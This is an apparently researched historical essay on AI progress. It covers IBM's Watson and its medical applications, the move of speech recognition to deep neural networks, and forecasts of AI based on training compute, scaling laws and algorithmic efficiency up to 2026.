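Watson's margin of victory is a poor measure of how well it answers questions. Its designers had warned that one or two games would prove little statistically, because players can bet everything on a few of the clues and quick reactions at the buzzer count for so much. Watson had won 64 per cent of its practice games against former contestants in 2010. The tests on thousands of unseen clues are better evidence, and they suggest that Watson was about as precise as a typical human winner.

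Watson's best-known mistake was answering "Toronto" to a clue about the airports of a US city. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) reports Ferrucci's explanation. Watson gave Toronto a confidence of 14 per cent, Chicago (the right answer) 11 per cent and Omaha 10 per cent. It would not have answered an ordinary clue with such low confidence, but the rules required an answer in the final round. The program treated the category, "U.S. Cities", only as weak evidence, because strict rules had failed in testing. For example, when the engineers restricted its answers to the twelve months for a category about months, it missed a clue whose answer was Ramadan.

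Some commentators saw the win as a sign of Moore's law. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT made this case in *Race Against the Machine*, published in October 2011, the same month as Allen and Greaves's article. They borrowed from Kurzweil the story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and so on. The amounts are manageable for the first half of the board and then become absurdly large. Assuming that computing power had doubled every 18 months since 1958, Brynjolfsson and McAfee calculated that it reached the second half of the board in 2006. They took Watson and Google's self-driving car as early signs of what to expect there.

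The experiments support part of this, since Watson needed computing that nobody could have afforded a decade or so earlier. But the date of 2006 depends on the assumed doubling time. The second half of the board begins in 2022 with two-year doublings, and in 1990 with one-year doublings. The picture also doesn't explain why computers could handle quiz questions in 2011 but not telephone conversation, which was on the same square.

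### Watson in medicine

IBM had always meant the quiz project to lead to products, and medicine was the most prominent application. By 2010 Ferrucci's team had run the quiz program unchanged on 188 diagnosis questions from a competition for doctors, including one that asked for the skin rash associated with Lyme disease. After the match Ferrucci described plans for a machine that would read a patient's data, offer several possible diagnoses, show the evidence for each and request information that would help it choose among them.

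The results were disappointing. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston put its Watson project on hold in 2016, after spending about $62 million without bringing it into routine care. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology, which doctors had trained largely on invented cases. IBM sold most of its health data business to an investment firm in 2022. By then it had put the Watson name on many products, some of which used little of the quiz program, so not all of these failures are evidence against DeepQA.

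Watson's *Jeopardy!* score measured a narrow ability. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, which the producers know and somebody has usually already written down. IBM could train on more than 14,000 clues at a time and measure every change against an answer key. A cancer patient's record is incomplete, the question is often which treatment to try, and specialists may disagree about the best one even afterwards. Faster processors and better precision on trivia did not provide an answer key for these cases.

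IBM's own tests had shown that its systems did not transfer easily to new kinds of question. PIQUANT had lost more than half of its accuracy when it moved from one set of short factual questions to another, and DeepQA needed several weeks of work to do well at TREC. One of the scientists put the quiz's test clues in chronological order and found that Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show's writers had started making them more playful. Hospital records were always going to be a much bigger step than a change of style on one television programme. IBM's history of the project lists later uses of Watson in finance, weather forecasting and water management, but does not mention medicine.

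## Neural networks in speech recognition, 2009 to 2017

In 2011, three researchers at Microsoft replaced one component of a hidden Markov model recogniser with a neural network and cut its errors on telephone conversations by about a third. Other groups had tried the same replacement in the early 1990s and gained little. This gap of about twenty years makes speech recognition a good case for asking whether progress had to wait for faster hardware or a better method.

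### What the network replaces

A hidden Markov model recogniser uses mixtures of bell curves to score thousands of states for each hundredth of a second of sound. Each state is a part of a speech sound between particular neighbouring sounds. A neural network takes over only the scoring.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by adjustable weights, adds the results, and converts the total *x* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The last layer has one unit per state and gives the probability of each state, given the sound. Back-propagation trains the network by comparing its output with the correct state, working backwards through the layers, and shifting every weight slightly to make the correct state more probable.

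The rest of the recogniser needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, so it divides each of the network's outputs by how common its state is in the training speech. In an invented example, the network gives 0.30 to a silence state that fills 10 per cent of the training speech, and 0.06 to an "f" state that fills 0.1 per cent. The scores are 3 and 60, so the sound is much stronger evidence for the "f". The dictionary, the language model and the search stay the same. Even the correct answers for training come from an older recogniser, which aligns the recordings with their transcripts.

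*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by four research groups, explains why neural networks might work better than mixtures of bell curves. Points near the surface of a sphere can be described with a few numbers, but a mixture of bell curves needs a great many. The four groups thought speech had a similarly simple structure, because a few movements of the mouth and throat produce all the variation in the sound. A network can also process several neighbouring slices of sound together, which most bell-curve systems handle badly.

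### Why the networks of the 1990s fell short

One of the best neural recognisers of the 1990s took part in the 1998 broadcast news test. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, put its error rate about 30 per cent above those of the best systems. The gap looks larger in the results in *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998). On the two halves of the test, the neural system got 21.7 and 20.0 per cent of the words wrong, against 14.5 and 12.4 for IBM, or about 50 per cent more errors. The team blamed much of the difference on having no way to adjust the system to individual speakers.

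Computing power was a constraint. According to Ellis, a network with 2,000 units in its middle layer took four days to train on 37 hours of speech and had an error rate of 38.6 per cent when used alone. With 4,000 units and 74 hours of speech, training took seven days and the error rate fell to 35.3 per cent. The largest network, with 8,000 units and 142 hours of speech, took 21 days to train on special-purpose hardware and reached 31.6 per cent.

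The networks' design mattered too. They had a single layer between input and output, and they usually predicted only the 50 or so basic sounds, regardless of what came before or after each one. Robinson and colleagues chose this small set because they had found that their networks worked best with fewer states than conventional recognisers used. The wider field believed a network could not learn to tell thousands of states apart.

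Adding layers made training harder. At every layer, back-propagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the sigmoid function, which is never more than 1/4. Unless the weights compensate, an error signal that passes through seven layers shrinks at least 16,000-fold, and the lowest layers learn almost nothing. Deng (2015) recalls in *From Speech Recognition to Language and Multimodal Processing* that most speech researchers who understood these obstacles moved on to other approaches.

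### From Toronto to telephone calls

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto found a way to train networks with many layers, even though back-propagation's corrections shrank as they passed down through them. Each layer first learned, without labels, to model the patterns in the layer below, and back-propagation then started from the resulting weights. Hardware was improving too, and in 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a software library that let programmers use its graphics processors for general calculation. Decades of government funding had also given speech laboratories large collections of transcribed recordings.

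In 2009 the Toronto group's neural network got 23.0 per cent of the speech sounds wrong on a small collection of read sentences, while a well-trained conventional system got 21.7 per cent wrong. Microsoft then tried a similar network on spoken search queries, with 24 hours of training speech. *Summary and Future Directions*, a textbook chapter by Microsoft researchers, gives its error rate as 37.3 per cent, slightly worse than the conventional system's 36.2. The rate dropped to 30.1 per cent when the researchers made the network predict context-dependent states, which the field had thought too numerous. There are usually thousands of these states, though this small task had only 761.

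Few people paid attention to neural networks in speech recognition until Seide, Li and Yu reported results on a public test in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011). They trained a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and 9,304 output states on 309 hours of telephone calls from the Switchboard collection. The word error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent on calls from NIST's 2003 test, and from 23.6 to 16.1 per cent on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test.

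Microsoft's best conventional system had an error rate of 18.6 per cent on the 2003 calls. It had learned from 2,000 hours of speech, more than six times as much as the network, and it adjusted itself to each speaker and combined several passes. The network matched it in a single pass without adjusting to the speaker. Much of the gain also carried over to other kinds of speech. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) report that error rates fell from 30.8 to 22.9 per cent on voicemail and from 33.9 to 24.4 per cent on teleconferences, although the training speech contained neither.

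Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, put the training time at about 30 days, for some twenty passes through the recordings on one or two graphics cards. They also disclose that 36 of the 40 speakers in the 2000 test appear in other calls in the training data. The 2003 calls share no speakers with the training data and show almost the same improvement, so the overlap can't explain the result.

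Gains on other tasks were smaller. Hinton and colleagues compared networks with conventional systems that had learned from the same recordings, except in Google's voice input, where the conventional system had more:

| Task | Training speech for the network | Conventional error rate | Network error rate | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls, 2003 test | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
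| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Microsoft voice search (whole queries) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The conventional systems for broadcast news and YouTube already adjusted to each speaker, which probably explains part of the difference.

### What training time bought

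Chen, Eversole and colleagues (2012), in *Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, published training times for several versions of Microsoft's telephone recogniser, measured on one graphics card:

| System | Training speech | Days of training | 2000 Switchboard test | 2003 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 309 hours | not given | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network, 9,304 states | 309 hours | 5.4 | 17.1% | 19.8% |
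| Network, 32,000 states | 309 hours | 11.5 | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| Same, with corrected labels | 309 hours | 19.8 | 15.8% | 18.9% |
| Conventional, best version | 2,000 hours | not given | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| Network, 32,000 states | 2,000 hours | 39.1 | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Same, with wider layers | 2,000 hours | 58.8 | 14.4% | 15.6% |

On 309 hours of speech, nearly four times as much training removed about 8 per cent of the errors on the 2000 test, or 4 per cent per doubling. Extra running time had given the older recognisers gains of roughly that size. Replacing bell curves with even the quickest of these networks removed 28 per cent of the errors.

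Deng writes that the networks' advantage grew with the amount of training speech, even in relative terms. This was true up to 309 hours, but with 2,000 hours the margin over the best conventional system on the 2000 test was slightly smaller, at 27 per cent.

Graphics cards mattered because training a network is hard to divide among ordinary computers. A conventional recogniser can learn on hundreds of servers, each processing its own recordings and sending in its totals at the end. But a network changes its weights after every few hundred slices of audio. Chen and colleagues at Microsoft calculated that, for a network with 100 million weights, each server would have to exchange about 800 megabytes every half second. A graphics card avoids this by doing the arithmetic in one place, and Hinton and colleagues put the speedup at between ten and a hundred times.

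### The same test to 2017, and the human error rate

The Switchboard part of the 2000 test became the standard test for measuring progress in the field. The rows up to 2013 come from Microsoft's papers and the textbook chapter, and the later rows come from the companies' own publications.

| Year | Laboratory | Training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Microsoft | 309 hours | 16.1% |
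| 2012 | IBM | 309 hours | 13.3% |
| 2013 | IBM | about 300 hours | 12.4% |
| 2015 | IBM | about 2,000 hours | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | about 2,000 hours | 5.8% |
| March 2017 | IBM | about 2,000 hours | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | about 2,000 hours | 5.1% |

IBM made its 2012 gain by training the network to get whole utterances right, not just single slices of audio. In 2013 it gave the network a short numerical description of each speaker's voice. The systems of 2015 to 2017 combined several kinds of network, including some that carry information forward from earlier in the sentence, and also used neural language models.

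In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recognition system had reached human parity. To measure human accuracy, the company had sent the test recordings through its usual commercial transcription service, in which one person types a transcript and a second listens and corrects it. The transcribers got 5.9 per cent of the words wrong on the Switchboard calls, where strangers discuss a set topic, and 11.3 per cent on the CallHome calls, where friends and relatives talk freely. The system's error rates were 5.8 and 11.0 per cent. The Switchboard part of the test has roughly 21,000 words, so the system's lead of 0.1 points there is about twenty words.

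IBM disputed the human figures five months later. It had several transcribers work independently, with another person checking their work, and the best of them got 5.1 per cent wrong on Switchboard and 6.8 per cent on CallHome. IBM's own system, at 5.5 and 10.3 per cent, was still behind the best transcriber on both, and by a wide margin on CallHome. Microsoft's system reached 5.1 per cent on Switchboard that August.

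IBM's argument was stronger, because a claim of parity should hold against careful transcribers as well as hurried ones. The machines also had an advantage on the Switchboard part, since they had been trained on recordings of most of its speakers. The parity claim looks weakest on CallHome, where IBM's human transcribers made a third fewer errors than its machine.

The gap in error rates between easy and hard recordings remained after the dispute. In mid-2025 the best English systems on a public leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face averaged error rates of 5 to 6 per cent across eight sets of recordings, but about 10 per cent on meetings, even with a microphone on each speaker. As of 2026, automatic transcription is a standard feature of phones and meeting software, but distant microphones, overlapping speech, strong accents and languages with few recordings still cause many more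 errors.

### Was hardware the missing ingredient?

On one reading of these events, the forecasters were right that hardware would drive progress, but they expected it too early. Apart from the hardware, nearly everything in the 2011 recogniser was old. Back-propagation dates from 1986, and the idea of putting a network inside a hidden Markov model recogniser from around 1990. The Switchboard recordings have been available in their current form since 1997, so a shortage of transcribed speech can't explain the delay on this task.

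Pretraining without labels, the one celebrated new idea, turned out to be optional. Seide and colleagues found that a seven-layer network starting from random weights came within 0.3 points of a pretrained one. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) describes the modern systems as quite similar to long-standing ones, but with more computing power, more training speech and better tricks for adjusting the weights.

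A rough calculation also favours hardware. Robinson and colleagues counted about 10^15 weight updates in their 21-day run. The 2011 network had 45 million weights and made twenty passes over 309 hours of speech (111 million slices), so it needed about 10^17 updates, which would have taken the 1998 machine nearly six years. The 2011 hardware did about 70 times as many updates a day, or roughly one doubling every two years.

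The other explanation is that the field lacked the right method, and the best evidence for it is a comparison of networks of equal size. Seide and colleagues found that a network with 45 million weights in one wide layer got 22.4 per cent of the words wrong on the 2000 test, while one with the same number of weights in seven layers got 17.1 per cent wrong. Widening the single layer to 16,000 units, which more than tripled the number of weights, lowered the error rate only to 22.1 per cent. A laboratory that had used faster hardware to run bigger versions of the 1990s design would have gained very little.

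Ellis's figures from 1998 support the same conclusion. Each time his group doubled both the size of the network and the amount of training speech, roughly quadrupling the computation, errors fell by about a tenth. At that rate, the neural system would have needed more than four further quadruplings to match IBM's winning score that year. With computing power doubling every 18 months, it would have reached that score in about 2011.

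A convincing demonstration did not need the hardware of 2011 either. Microsoft's voice search network had about 19 million weights and 24 hours of training speech. If training also took twenty passes, it needed about 3 × 10^15 weight updates, or about ten weeks on the 1998 machine. By around 2001, it should have taken three weeks on similar hardware. By 2012, Google and IBM were training deep networks on clusters of ordinary processors, using new methods that tolerated the slow exchange of weights. Large clusters had existed for years before anyone developed those methods.

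Rerunning old systems can help separate the effects of hardware and technique. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network by Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories that read handwritten digits from postcodes. The original took three days to learn from 7,291 small images on a workstation. Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 82 of the 2,007 test images. He then kept the same images and network size but added later techniques, such as shifting the images slightly during training and using a better rule for adjusting the weights. With about four times as much training, the mistakes fell to 32. This would have taken less than two weeks on the 1989 workstation, so for that task the hardware had been sufficient for decades and the techniques were missing.

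The digit network had fewer than 10,000 weights, though, and the 2011 speech network had 45 million. A method that runs easily on an old workstation for digits may be far too demanding for speech, as the six-year estimate suggests. The nearest equivalent for speech is a 2021 result from Zoltán Tüske and colleagues at IBM, who trained on the same 300 or so hours of Switchboard calls and got 5.0 per cent of the words wrong on the 2000 test, against 16.1 per cent ten years earlier. The training recordings can't explain the improvement. Better methods and much more computing both can, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

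Reruns also benefit from hindsight. Karpathy knew which techniques worked because other people had spent three decades finding out, mostly on much faster machines. Researchers in 2009 did not have that knowledge. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, write that training was so slow, even on graphics processors, that nobody could establish which parts of the first successful recipe mattered. Even on the small set of read sentences, the Toronto group could not train all 192 combinations of the eight depths, four widths and six input lengths it was considering. A laboratory in 1998 could have tried five combinations a year, at ten weeks a run.

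Faster hardware was therefore needed to find the method as well as to run it, which is the strongest point in the forecasters' favour. The wait after the hardware arrived was about four years, counting from the release of CUDA to the telephone result, or about ten, counting from when a patient laboratory could have trained the voice search network. But the forecasters could not have worked out either date beforehand. In 1998 the computation needed was about a hundred times that of the largest training run Robinson's team had managed, and nobody could have calculated this without knowing the network's design.

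## Forecasts from training compute since 2018

With deep networks, researchers could train the same kind of network with ten, a hundred or a thousand times as many operations and measure how much its results improved. Moravec had to assume how capability depended on computing power. Since 2018, most forecasts of AI based on computing power have started from such measurements.

Current forecasters count the compute that developers actually use for training, whereas Moravec worked from what a $1,000 machine could do. They also account for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. This directly addresses Allen and Greaves's complaint that Kurzweil neglected software. But nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, and the forecast dates depend heavily on it.

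### The break around 2012

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which made training compute a common measure of progress in AI. They estimated how many operations were used to train the best-known systems since 2012, from the image recogniser AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program published in October 2017. The largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have given about a sevenfold increase.

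Better chips explain little of the growth in training compute. The remaining factor of more than 40,000 came from the move to graphics processors, running many of them at once, and larger budgets. In 2019 other OpenAI staff extended the record back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. Sevilla and colleagues later placed the end of this slower trend at around 2010.

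The break in the compute trend came at about the time extra compute began to produce better results in image and speech recognition. Few laboratories would have spent millions of dollars training a hidden Markov model system, because its error rate would have levelled off. After 2012, good results attracted money, which bought more compute. Growth in training compute since then is partly a result of progress in AI, so it is a less independent predictor of that progress than chip prices were.

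The 3.4-month doubling didn't last. In 2018, Ryan Carey calculated for AI Impacts that budgets could sustain it for another 3.5 to 10 years at most, but the largest runs fell behind almost at once. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations by OpenAI's estimate, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, took about 3 × 10^23. Compute had roughly doubled in 31 months, when the trend implied growth of more than 500-fold. AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large run for its time, which exaggerates the slowdown. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024, doubling about every five or six months.

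### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers score a language model by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next in a text. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the right word a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent. Pretraining is the stage in which developers adjust the model on huge amounts of text to minimize this loss.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that a language model's loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about −0.05. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Starting from a loss of 2.0, the first tenfold increase lowers it to 1.78 and the second to 1.59. The typical probability the model gives the right word rises from 13.5 to 16.8 and then 20.4 per cent. This relationship is called a scaling law, but it is a curve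 fitted to experiments and holds only for a particular way of building and training the model.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. A model a quarter the size, trained on more text with the same compute, performed better. Anyone who had extended the 2020 curve would have underestimated how well a model could perform with that much compute.

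Loss is also a long way from an ability that anyone cares about. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted test scores from compute without going through loss. Earlier researchers had usually predicted the loss and then converted it into a score, which compounds the errors of both steps. The Apple team instead used

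−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

where *Q* is the share of questions answered correctly, *C* is the training compute, and *A* and α are constants fitted for each test. Suppose a model trained with 10^21 operations scores 40 per cent and one trained with 10^22 scores 60 per cent. Then −ln *Q* fell from 0.92 to 0.51, a factor of 0.56. Two more tenfold increases give 0.28 and 0.16, or scores of about 75 and 85 per cent.

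To check the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to small training runs and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve tests, the predictions missed by two percentage points on average, with errors of half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on school mathematics problems. These results are far better evidence that compute raises scores than the fact that both rose over the same period. But the largest of these runs used about 4 × 10^22 operations, about 2,500 times fewer than a run of 10^26. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's average result on a programming test from runs with a thousandth of its compute, although performance on individual problems didn't always improve smoothly.

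### Effective compute

A scaling law describes one training method. Because methods improve, forecasters convert the improvements into an equivalent increase in compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

Suppose a developer trains one model in 2024 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with 4 × 10^25, and that methods become six times as efficient each year. Each operation in 2026 then achieves as much as 36 operations in 2024, so the later run's effective compute is 1.44 × 10^27, or 144 times that of the earlier run. The extra operations contribute 2 doublings and the better methods 5.2, so methods account for 72 per cent of the growth measured in doublings.

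Converting efficiency gains into equivalent compute assumes that better methods and more compute are interchangeable. A sixfold gain in efficiency means only that a developer can reach last year's performance with a sixth of last year's compute. As with the neural networks of the 1990s, a larger run of the old design may never produce the new abilities that better methods make possible, even with six times more compute.

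### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed forecast of this kind before the recent boom was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She wanted a date for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long review by the blogger Scott Alexander, sets out the method, which runs roughly as follows:

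1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much training compute a neural network of that power would need with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce the requirement each year to allow for algorithmic progress.
4. Estimate how much compute a developer could afford each year, from chip prices and willingness to spend.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

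Moravec had matched the speed of a machine to the speed of a brain. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a machine, which is far more than the machine performs in a second. Because nobody knew the answer, she used several reference points, or anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. Another was the computation performed by all animal nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41. She gave most weight to estimates in between, and her median date was around 2050.

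Many of Cotra's inputs held up well. When the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, she assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on a single run by 2025. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander calls her premises impressively correct but her conclusion twenty years too late. He attributes the error to one parameter she got badly wrong, the speed of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three years.

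A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on the rate at which methods improve. It assumes that transformative AI would take 10^33 operations with 2020 methods, and that $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025. After that, spending doubles every two years and the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra supposed. The table changes only the rate at which methods improve.

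| | Requirement halves every 2.5 years | Requirement falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed in 2025 | 2.5 × 10^32 | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| Shortfall in 2025 | 625,000 times | 320 times |
| Further wait | about 15 years | about 2.4 years |
| Date | 2040 | 2027 |

With no algorithmic progress, the date would be about 2049. Neither 2027 nor 2040 deserves much trust, because the figure of 10^33 is a guess and Cotra also put limits on how far methods could improve. The judgement that she was twenty years late is provisional too, since it compares her date with current expectations and the transformation she defined has not yet happened. But she moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022, well before most of the recent progress.

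### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In December 2021 Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, the essay in which he cited Moravec's 1988 book as an early failure of the same kind. He argued that the brain's computing power is almost no guide to how much a machine needs, because a machine would use different methods. Similarly, knowing how much energy a bird uses would not have helped a forecaster work out when people would build aeroplanes.

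Alexander found another of Yudkowsky's arguments especially persuasive. Cotra's model allowed for steady improvement in algorithms, but AI had also advanced through changes of paradigm, from hand-written rules to search to neural networks. Nobody can predict when these changes will come, and each one can sharply reduce the compute required. Yudkowsky concluded that AI would arrive sooner than the report implied.

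The report's defenders replied that he had mostly criticised assumptions it never made. On their reading, Cotra estimated how much compute would be enough even without great new ideas, and didn't claim that developers would copy the brain or grow a mind by simulated evolution. She kept that estimate separate from her overall view of the date. Her defenders could also point out that her model fitted past progress reasonably well.

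Events over the next five years supported Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's forecast was too late. They also supported Cotra's view of how progress would happen, because developers did reach much greater abilities by training neural networks on enormous amounts of compute, which was far from a consensus view in 2020. Yudkowsky's argument was a good reason to widen Cotra's range and shift it earlier, but he declined to offer a date of his own and so gave planners no alternative to hers.

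### Compute and capability by 2026

Developers now change so many things between models that separating the effects of hardware and methods takes care. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. But researchers can compare the difficulty of two tests if some models took both, and a chain of such overlaps links GPT-4 to models released years later. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models gained 0.55 units a year, give or take about 0.1.

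Ho and colleagues then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they needed models that differed in size but shared a recipe, and Meta had released three such families under the name LLaMA. The average *k* was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 units a year. Developers would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute to get the same gain from hardware.

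That leaves about 0.25 units a year for physical compute, or growth of 4.5-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's separate count of training runs. On these figures, methods contributed slightly more than half of the progress. The calculation attributes all progress that didn't come from physical compute to better methods, much as Grace did for chess, so it also counts improvements in training data as algorithmic progress.

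The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three LLaMA families gave yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times, and the full range is 1 to 50 times. Across that range, the date in the simplified version of Cotra's calculation varies from 2049 to before 2025. Forecasters today have far better data than Moravec had, but the estimate they depend on most is based on twelve models from one company.

Reasoning models weakened the link between pretraining and capability. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

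*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Models without reasoning would have needed nearly four years to gain those 22 points, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, but a law fitted to pretraining would have missed this gain.

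Progress in pretraining itself then sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

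Over the same period, the supply of chips grew without a comparable jump. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Better methods may not have caused the break in the loss curve, because OpenAI could have given a much larger share of its chips to pretraining. But nobody could have predicted the break from the chip supply.

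Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 further weaken the link between compute and capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and the physicist who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. At almost the same time, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief architect, disclosed on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

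Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4's training in early 2023 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Growth of 4.5-fold a year from there gives about 1.8 × 10^27 by early 2026, at least 18 times what most Claude models used. With the value of *k* that Ho and colleagues found, an 18-fold shortfall corresponds to about half a unit, or nearly a year of progress. On this rough comparison, a forecaster who knew Anthropic's true compute and assumed its methods were no better than average would have expected most Claude models to trail the frontier by that much.

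*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not just moved the work to a later stage of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that, as worded, the figure may not cover Mythos and Fable, the company's most capable lines, which could have used more. If they did, compute still separates the best models from other excellent ones.

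Ho and colleagues found that methods accounted for a little over half of recent progress, and *My picture of the present in AI* suggests perhaps 60 or 80 per cent. Anthropic's figures fit the upper end better. If the ceiling is 10^26, a Claude model from autumn 2026 used at most five times GPT-4's compute. If methods improved sixfold a year for three and a half years, they added a factor of about 530, or about 80 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

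### If compute growth slows

The formula of Ho and colleagues also gives a first estimate of what happens when developers can no longer multiply their compute every year. The table holds algorithmic progress at its recent rate and varies only the growth of training compute. The last column uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues found that an extra unit of capability goes with a roughly 40-fold longer horizon.

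| Growth of training compute | Capability gained per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times a year (recent trend) | 0.55 units | 4 months |
| 2.5 times a year (recent growth in chip sales) | 0.45 units | 5 months |
| None | 0.30 units | 7.5 months |

On this view, if compute stopped growing, progress would slow by a little less than half. The range around that estimate is wide because Ho and colleagues put the gain at fixed compute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

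The table assumes that researchers would go on finding better methods at the same rate without any growth in compute. In a model that Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker developed for METR, better methods instead come from experiments, which use part of a company's growing stock of compute. Because compute and the time horizon had both grown at steady rates since 2019, they derived that the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

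They applied this to OpenAI's compute plans, in which growth slows later in the decade. In the resulting forecast, a model that completes month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability arrives about seven years later than it would if the trend continued. The forecast assumes that AI systems won't speed up research so much that methods keep improving even when compute doesn't grow. Recent measurements don't yet show the kind of slowdown they modelled.

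### Compute for experiments

The best argument for using compute as a guide to progress also assumes that experiments produce better methods. If researchers find better methods by running thousands of trials, then algorithmic progress depends partly on hardware progress. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the gains but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

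Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for this, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a company quadruples its research labour, human or artificial, without adding compute, it makes progress 2.1 times as fast. Quadrupling only its compute makes progress 1.9 times as fast, and quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. Both matter because researchers come up with the ideas and need compute to find out which ones work.

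METR estimated that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up. Tadepalli replied that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute. When he counted that extra compute separately, AI's share fell below half. He argues that regulators who want to slow progress should therefore limit compute for research as well as for the final training run.

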